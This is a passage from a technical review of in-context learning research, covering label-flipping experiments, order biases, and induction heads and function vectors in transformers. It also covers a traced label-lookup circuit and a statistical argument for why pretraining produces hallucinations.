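They then built a task that no pretraining data could contain. The models had to identify which of two researchers had written each of the private messages the pair had sent each other. Pretraining may have taught the models what identifying an author involves, but only the examples could connect each person's writing style with a name. All the LLaMA-2 models beat chance, and larger ones did better. This is some of the clearest evidence that recognition is not a complete explanation.

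### Flipped and invented labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models would follow examples that contradict what the labels mean. They used six tasks with two labels each and gave 16 examples per label. When they flipped every label in the examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a model they group with InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the examples on most questions. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed above chance.

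When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of the base GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter one, dropped to about chance but not clearly below it. The models no longer consistently followed the labels' usual meanings, but they hadn't adopted the flipped ones either.

Invented labels were easier. When Wei and colleagues replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small models lost much more. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. They also tried a task without language, in which models had to classify lists of 16 numbers by a hidden linear rule. The largest model from OpenAI's Codex family beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

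Pan and colleagues found a similar split between small and large models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same with larger models and longer prompts. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points after eight randomly labelled examples. When the researchers replaced the labels with numbers and removed all instructions, large models kept improving with more examples, but small ones did not. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did as well with numbers as with real labels. It could therefore learn a new mapping, even though Wei and colleagues could not get it to reverse a familiar one.

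Wei and colleagues conclude that large models can override what they learned in pretraining and small ones cannot. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their experiments, small models did change their predictions when the labels were flipped. Large models followed flipped labels with less confidence than normal labels, and this gap in confidence stopped shrinking well before the context window was full. Telling the models in an instruction that the labels were flipped helped only at first. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if models can partly override a label's usual meaning and larger models can override more of it.

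More recent work on small models is also mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that prompts cannot make them adopt flipped labels. However, his main measure is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

The accuracies he reports are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 90.4% on SST-2 without examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The model followed the flipped examples about half the time, and accuracy was still falling as he added more. Eight examples may have been too few, since Wei and colleagues used 32 for such a task.

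*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for some tasks. All the models tested, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection, so size alone evidently does not determine whether a model can learn them.

### What instruction tuning changed

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after further training on many language tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned models were better at using invented labels. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 9.6 points, so that it nearly matched the untuned 62-billion-parameter model.

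Flipped labels gave the opposite result. When all the labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it mostly followed the examples, while no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Instruction tuning had strengthened both the use of examples and the reliance on prior knowledge, but it strengthened the reliance on prior knowledge more. This is probably because labels in the tuning data nearly always mean what they appear to mean, so relying on their usual meanings rarely causes errors during tuning.

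Min and colleagues found a similar result with MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 further trained on worked examples of many tasks. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that this further training teaches a model to rely on the simplest clues in a prompt, such as its format, and to ignore how inputs and labels match up.

It is unclear how far this applies to InstructGPT. Text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels better than any Flan-PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not compare the InstructGPT models with GPT-3 directly, because they could not tell whether the two families had the same base models.

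### Order, balance and wording

In the Bayesian example above, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because each one multiplies the odds by four wherever it appears. Language models, however, are sensitive to order. When Xie and colleagues tested small transformers on artificial text, putting the same four examples into all 24 possible orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points. Zhao and colleagues (2021) had already found large swings in GPT-3's accuracy, and Lu and colleagues (2021) also studied the problem.

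Zhao and colleagues traced part of it to three biases, which Krishna Kumar lists:

- Majority-label bias favours the label that appears most often in the examples. If three of four reviews are positive, the model leans towards "positive".
- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt.
- Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in pretraining text, whatever the examples contain.

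Recency affects which labelling rule a model follows, as well as which single labels it predicts. Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or from flipped to correct. Once a model had seen equal numbers of both, it tended to follow whichever kind came last, which a learner that weighed all the evidence equally would not do.

Wording can matter as much as order. Krishna Kumar cites earlier studies in which changing a label from "positive" to "great" shifted accuracy by tens of points. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, prompts that people had written specifically for each dataset did not always beat prompts that gave only the inputs and labels.

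Zhao and colleagues proposed calibration, which adjusts the probabilities of the label words to offset the model's bias towards some of them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that calibration generally raised accuracy in two open models and made them less sensitive to wrong labels.

Order sensitivity is also relevant to whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one group's finding that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a learner's predictions should not change, on average, when it adds examples it has generated itself. *AutoElicit* also cites work that finds in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning. The violation rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model could still recognise tasks in an approximate way.

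The evidence on whether newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples than GPT-3 is indirect. The many-shot experiments compared short prompts with long ones, so they do not show that a newer model would be less sensitive when given the same four examples.

### Which tasks call for learning

Recognising a task the model already knows can explain most of the benefit of examples in translation and in familiar tasks with meaningful labels, such as sentiment classification. The model has to learn when the answer depends on something found only in the prompt, such as an arbitrary code or the writing styles of two strangers. GPT-3's word-unscrambling puzzles probably involve some of both, because the model already knew the words even if it had not seen such puzzles.

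The same kind of network can learn a task from examples or recognise one it already knows. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. When the set was small, the network identified which process had produced a sequence and used the probabilities it had memorised, so it failed on new processes. When the set was large, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for new processes. For sets in between, it first learned this general method, then lost it and relied on memorisation as training continued.

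Similar competition may occur in language models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) disguised the inputs to measure how much a model learns beyond recognising the task. In one version, they replaced some of the words using a fixed code, so "school" might become "apple" every time. In the other, they chose each replacement at random, so there was no code to learn. Both versions leave the same words unchanged as clues to the task, so a higher score with the fixed code is a sign that the model learned from the prompt.

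With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon reviews with the fixed code and 64.7% with random replacement. The gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1 with 50 examples. On Winogrande, the pronoun test, none of the four main models gained more than 1.8 points. The gaps were no larger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and they were about the same after instruction tuning. Fang and colleagues picked examples that contained the question's disguised words, so the gaps might be smaller with randomly chosen examples.

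A model can also learn enough from examples to make good predictions without being able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 examples of an invented rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes, set to low, medium or high, and a yes-or-no label that depended on only a few of them. The examples were enough to identify the rule uniquely. The models predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When asked for the rule, they named nearly every attribute as relevant and never gave exactly the right set. The rules they stated predicted labels with only 50% to 63% accuracy.

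The models could apply a correct rule much better when they were given one, so applying rules was not the main obstacle. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help them find the rule. They may have predicted labels by comparing each new case with similar ones in the prompt, which requires no explicit rule.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one family of rules, using exercises in both stating rules and predicting labels. The model then recovered 97% of new rules in that family and predicted labels with 98% accuracy, and it did about as well on two other families. When they trained it only to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but its direct predictions fell to chance.

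## What happens inside the network when it uses the examples?

Changing the labels in a prompt shows what a model takes from its examples, but not how the network does it. Researchers study that by recording and altering the numbers inside a network while it processes a prompt. They cannot do this with GPT-3 because OpenAI never made its weights public, so what they know about the mechanism comes from other models, such as GPT-J, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Applying these findings to GPT-3 is a reasonable inference, since these models are also transformers trained to predict the next token. But most of them are far smaller than GPT-3, and some of the findings change with size.

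### Attention, ablation and patching

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each attention head computes shorter lists from the residual stream, called queries, keys and values. The head compares the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, then adds the weighted average of the values at those positions to the current position. The keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, while the values are what it copies from them.

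Researchers test what an attention head does in two ways. In ablation, they switch the head off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the model then does worse, but switching off random heads does little harm, the model was using that head. In patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a label, and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, that activation carries information about the detail. Ablation can miss a head whose work other heads also do, so using both methods gives stronger evidence.

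### Induction heads copy what came next last time

Suppose a prompt reads "K 7 M 2 K", with each character a token. If the pattern repeats, 7 comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies into each position a record of the token before it. The position of 7 now holds the information that K came before it.
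2. In a later layer, the second K supplies a query that matches this record, so another head attends to the position of 7.
3. That head copies the 7 and raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it doesn't depend on having memorized the pair.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better. Early in training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. The jump never occurred in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. When the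 researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the jump occurred in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in deeper models.

The strongest evidence comes from small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their large models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. Something else that forms in the same period could be responsible.

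Some induction heads in a large model match more than exact tokens. In one test, each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories, as in "June grape: 1". One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, even though the words differed. Matching by category in this way is close to labelling by example.

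*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models on a narrow task, predicting artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect.

Copying can also mislead a model. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that predictions of "Potter" there got worse as induction heads formed.

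### Function vectors carry the task

To complete a prompt such as "hot -> cold, tall -> short, early ->", the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites and then find the opposite of "early". It cannot copy the answer, "late", because that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) looked for a part of the network that represents the task. They ran a model on many prompts for one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A few heads raised the probability of the correct answer much more than the rest. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the top ten heads and called the sum a function vector.

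They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network while the model read a prompt with no examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% |
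| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word means, adding the vector for opposites raised how often it gave the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Adding the vector in a late layer had far less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers after it. A function vector for capital cities would then lead those layers to retrieve the capital of whichever country the prompt names, as task recognition requires, rather than contain a specific answer such as "Paris".

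Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow, partway through the network, as the "task vector". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, patching in the vector at the arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of a normal few-shot prompt, while prompts with neither examples nor vector reached only 10–20%.

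Hendel and colleagues also tested the model with a prompt that demonstrated one task, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, and a vector from another, such as capitalising the letter. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector once it has formed. They tested only tasks with one-token answers, and a task that takes several steps may need more than one vector.

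### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

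Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

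Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from what each team measured. Induction heads did matter more for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in most of the models. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, which copying helps to predict, but copying helps less with finding a word's opposite.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but does not remove it.

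The two kinds of head are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

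Gibson and colleagues found counterparts of both mechanisms in their two-layer transformers. Some networks learned the task by estimating probabilities from the sequence itself, using an induction head. Others had memorised the training processes and recognised which one had produced the sequence. They built a task vector identifying the process, which later layers used to retrieve its probabilities.

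### How single examples build the vector

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this idea for function vectors, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. For each example, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. They then fitted a weighted sum of these single-example vectors to the vector from the full prompt. The fitted vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the full-prompt vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the fitted vector to a prompt without examples restored most of the effect of the real one.

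The weights depend on how clearly an example identifies the task. In a prompt about past tenses, "cut -> cut" fits both the past tense and copying, while "go -> went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In one set with ten examples, the unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention when the model processed each example separately. When later examples could draw on earlier ones, as they normally do, the share rose to 61%.

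This resembles the Bayesian account of task recognition, in which each example multiplies the odds of a task by some factor and so adds a fixed amount to the log odds. An example that fits two tasks equally well does not change the odds between them. The resemblance does not prove that the network computes these odds.

Some of the attention heads involved make the answer worse. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026), three small Pythia models had to label pairs of numbers by a hidden rule. Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Switching off the suppressing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though the models were weak at these tasks to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%. One group of heads that suppressed correct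 answers on a number task supported them on a task about opposites, so a head's effect depends on the task.

### A circuit for foo and bar

Function vectors work well for tasks the model already knows. Arbitrary labels pose a different problem, because the link between a kind of sentence and a label exists only in the prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models with three to four billion parameters handle such prompts. The models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A prompt of this kind might read:

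```
The soup was cold -> bar
We laughed all evening -> foo
The room smelled damp -> bar
Our host was charming -> foo
I want my money back ->
```

The answer should be "bar", because complaints get "bar" and compliments get "foo". The network gets this answer by storing each label with the class of its sentence, then looking up the label for the new sentence's class.

Gao and Gao score a model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The margin is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so at a margin of 1 nat the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. The numbers below are for Qwen unless stated otherwise.

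**Storing the examples.** Each label token becomes a slot in a small memory. Its value is the label itself. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers attend from the label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the slot, where it serves as the key. For the prompt above, the memory looks like this:

| Line | Key: class of the sentence | Value: label | Same class as the new sentence? |
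|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | bar | yes |
| 2 | compliment | foo | no |
| 3 | complaint | bar | yes |
| 4 | compliment | foo | no |

Patching separates the effects of the keys from those of the values. Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the correct answer. Copying only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, from this run into a run on the original prompt reproduced 86% of the swap's effect. When they instead kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the effect passed through the keys. In the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats, in the same direction as replacing the sentence, while patching the values moved it by only +0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats, so the memory carries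 the class and little else about the sentence.

The evidence for individual writer heads is weaker. None accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

At the final arrow, the network computes the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two attention heads do much of this computation. When Gao and Gao replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose new sentence had the opposite class, they reproduced 40% of the change in the answer. Doing the same with random pairs of heads reproduced almost none of it.

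About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. In the example, they attend mainly to lines 1 and 3 and copy "bar". They work like induction heads, except that they match a class of sentence instead of a token. Heads and other components in the last layers turn most of this copied information into probabilities for the next token.

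Ablating twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. In a separate patching test, the outputs of twenty readers carried about 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class. No single reader is necessary. Each head directly adds at most 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao amplified three readers to make up for seventeen missing ones, they recovered only part of the loss, so the other readers must contribute something that those three lack.

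Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied an earlier label would often be wrong. When there is no label to copy, the heads that copy labels mostly attend to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. They have to attend somewhere because each head's attention weights must add up to 1.

A signal at the final arrow draws attention away from the sink when some label has occurred more than once. Sixteen heads in early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads collect this information at the arrow. The signal then lowers the score of the first position relative to the slots. Gao and Gao describe the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching slots with a formula, which in simplified form is:

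share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + R + e^S)

Here n is the number of matching slots, L is the score of each slot, S is the score of the first position, and R covers all other positions. With made-up numbers, let n = 2, e^L = 4, R = 4 and e^S = 32. The share is 8/44, or 18%. If the gate lowers S by 3 nats, e^S falls to about 1.6 and the share rises to 59%. In three strong readers, the gate lowered the first position's score relative to the matching slots by 1.75 to 3.65 nats.

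When the prompt had four different labels, one reader head put 91% of its attention on the first position. When the prompt had two labels, each used twice, the head put 21% there. Qwen also gave the correct label more often as the number of examples per class increased, from about 20% of the time with one example to 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors lowered the margin by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels, and adding the gate signal back by hand recovered nearly all of that loss. This supports the link between the detectors, the gate and the answer. But the detectors account for only about half of the gate signal's range, and only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty readers tested. Gao and Gao could not fully trace the rest.

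Experiments with a small transformer trained from scratch suggest why a gate develops. The network learned the task without a gate when copying a label was always right. When the training data made copying useless unless a label had repeated, a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task.

**Countering recency.** The readers favour later slots, which is a problem in the example because the last label, "foo", is wrong. A set of 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lowers the probability of the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly tripled the average margin, so they also weaken correct answers, but their removal left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The brakes offset the recency bias that researchers see in few-shot prompts, but not fully, since reordering the examples still moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

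To check whether they had found enough of the circuit, Gao and Gao kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of the others with typical values. About 60% of the margin remained. With 189 heads active, the margin was larger than in the intact model, because many of the replaced heads normally reduce it. This tests only how the network reads the memory, since the label slots came from the intact model.

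### How far the circuit extends

The other two models have the same main parts, but Llama's gate is weaker. When no label repeated, Llama still output a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors changed the gate signal in all three models, but the answer changed as predicted only in Qwen.

Gao and Gao also found the circuit's main parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they used meaningful words as labels, the influence of the examples grew faster with model size than that of the words' meanings, which may explain why larger models follow flipped labels better. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the heads identified in the base model still retrieved arbitrary labels. This result comes from only one model, but it fits the idea that later training mostly builds on abilities from pretraining.

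The circuit can only look up classes that the network already represents. Gao and Gao tested rules based on the third letter of a word or on whether a count was odd or even, and the models never learned them, however many examples the prompt included. The network had no usable signal for the class at the final arrow. When the researchers wrote a class signal into the network by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The models could therefore learn to link complaints with "bar" from the prompt, but they needed a concept of a complaint from pretraining.

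The study covers short sentences and up to twelve examples, with two classes in most tests and mostly single-token labels. It does not cover following instructions, writing long answers or choosing among many classes. The attention formula fitted most heads on prompts with twelve examples but overestimated their attention to matching slots on prompts with eighteen, so the account may need changes even for somewhat longer prompts of the same kind.

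### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another possible explanation is that processing the prompt works like a small version of training. Pretraining uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Attention could produce the same prediction that such a step would lead to, without changing any of the network's weights.

Suppose the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find weights w so that w·x predicts y. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

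Loss(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Its gradient is −Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, this is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step against the gradient, with step size η, gives:

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is therefore:

ŷ = w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the step size η is 0.2. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is 2×1 + 4×2 = 10, so w = 0.2×10 = 2. For x = 3, the prediction is 6, which is right if the rule is to double the input. This step size happens to suit these examples. With η = 0.1, one step would give a prediction of 3, and the method would need more steps.

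A linear attention head, which uses the match between query and key directly as the weight, can compute the same formula. Each example supplies xᵢ as its key and yᵢ as its value, and the new input supplies x as the query. The matches are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6. The head gets this answer without computing w. In their work on how examples add up, Wang and colleagues note that this rule is the best possible for a single layer of linear attention on such regression tasks.

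The main objection is that most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on simple problems such as linear regression. Hendel and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the w in this account would be for language models on more complex tasks, though they cite Dai and colleagues (2022), who report a connection to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks. Real language models also use softmax attention and other nonlinear layers, so the simple algebra does not carry over directly.

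Even where the formula fits, it describes both gradient descent and a lookup that adds up earlier answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. The reader heads do something close to this lookup when they copy labels from sentences of the same class, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembled a gradient update. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads instead favour examples that make the task clear over examples that resemble the query. The tasks may explain this difference. To name a capital city, the model mainly has to identify the task, because the answer is in its weights, whereas to answer "foo" or "bar" it has to find the right label in the prompt.

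## Why does training on text produce fluent statements without support?

Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a pattern's influence depends on how often it occurs. To use made-up numbers, suppose a rule of grammar lowers the loss by 0.01 on one token in ten. Over GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, the rule reduces the total loss by 300 million. Suppose also that a single document gives the opening year of the bridge from the earlier example. Raising the year's probability from 0.15 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 1.79 on that one token. Training therefore strongly favours well-formed sentences about bridges and barely favours the right year for this one.

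Some facts never appear in the training text, so training cannot teach them, but the model still has to spread its probability over possible continuations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

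In this preprint and its later *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They reach this conclusion by comparing the tasks of writing statements and judging them.

### Judging statements and writing them

The judging task is a test in which half of the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test without extra training. It assigns each statement a probability, and the tester counts the statement as judged valid if that probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

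err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err is the probability that the model produces a false statement when it writes freely.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements that the model misjudges in the test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
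- δ is the calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

Suppose each possible statement gives a birthday for one of 100 people, so 100 statements are true and 36,400 are false. Writers mention all 100 people equally often, but the training data happen to cover only 80 of them. Model A memorises those 80 birthdays and gives each a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all dates for the other 20 people, so each of these statements has a probability of 1/36,500. That is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so model A rejects all of them, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%.

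Model B memorises the same 80 birthdays but assigns all of its probability to them, so it never generates a statement about anyone else. This also leaves zero probability for the 20 true statements that were not in its training data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the misjudged share | 20% | 20% |
| Ratio of valid to false statements | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Calibration gap | 0% | 20% |
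| Lower bound on false statements | 19.73% | none |
| Actual rate of false statements | 19.95% | 0% |

The factor of two arises because the |E| false statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model rates a false statement above the threshold, it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging.

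Rejecting a true statement is a different kind of mistake, since writing it would do no harm, but in a calibrated model such rejections lead to false statements. In the example, true statements with a total frequency of 20% fall below the threshold, so a calibrated model must give 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up very little of that probability, because they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so false statements get the rest. Model B avoids giving false statements this probability only because it is badly calibrated.

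Pretraining penalizes model B. Kalai and colleagues define the loss over all text from the source, including documents outside the training set, so a new document about any of the other 20 people would give model B an infinite loss. Smaller gaps also raise the loss. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the source text, but a model gives them 90% of its probability. This split contributes −0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.545 to the loss, while an 80/20 split would contribute 0.500. The model can lower its loss by scaling down the probabilities of these statements and scaling up the rest. The general proof shows that δ equals the slope of the loss under such a rescaling, so any model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a small δ. Measurements on base models broadly agree with this prediction.

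A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gives every statement the same probability meets it, even though almost everything that model writes is false. Calibration in this sense means only that, on average, the model is as confident as its knowledge warrants.

### The singleton rate

The bound is higher when statements are harder to judge. Spelling follows rules, so a model can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" even if it has never seen that sentence. Its err_iiv for spelling can be close to zero, in which case the bound does not imply any errors. Birthdays are harder because no rule predicts them. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues point out that what a model has learned cannot depend on a date it never saw, so the date might as well be picked at random after training ends. The model judges statements about such facts no better than a coin toss. Doubling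 an error rate of one half gives one, so the hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the probability that a question concerns a fact missing from the training data.

That probability looks impossible to measure from the training data alone, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, estimates how much is missing. For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

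err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unlucky sample of training examples, and its 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

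Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is the figure without the correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives:

| Training examples | Correction for wrong answers | Correction for sample size | Lower bound |
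|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 points | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 0.55 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.55 points | 0.5 points | 18.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.55 points | 0.02 points | 19.4% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number and so rules nothing out. A model trained on so few examples may still hallucinate, but the proof is too loose to show whether it must. For web-sized data, the corrections hardly matter.

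A calibrated model can come close to this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. For all other questions, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 20.0%, again with 99% probability.

This algorithm makes no mistakes on the singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. Their number indicates how many facts the data lack altogether, and the forced errors concern those missing facts. A real model may also fail to memorise a singleton, which would add to the errors.

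Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not remove the problem, and the theorem already covers text that contains them. These answers reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's, so a calibrated model learns to abstain where people abstain and still guesses elsewhere.

### Where the assumptions matter

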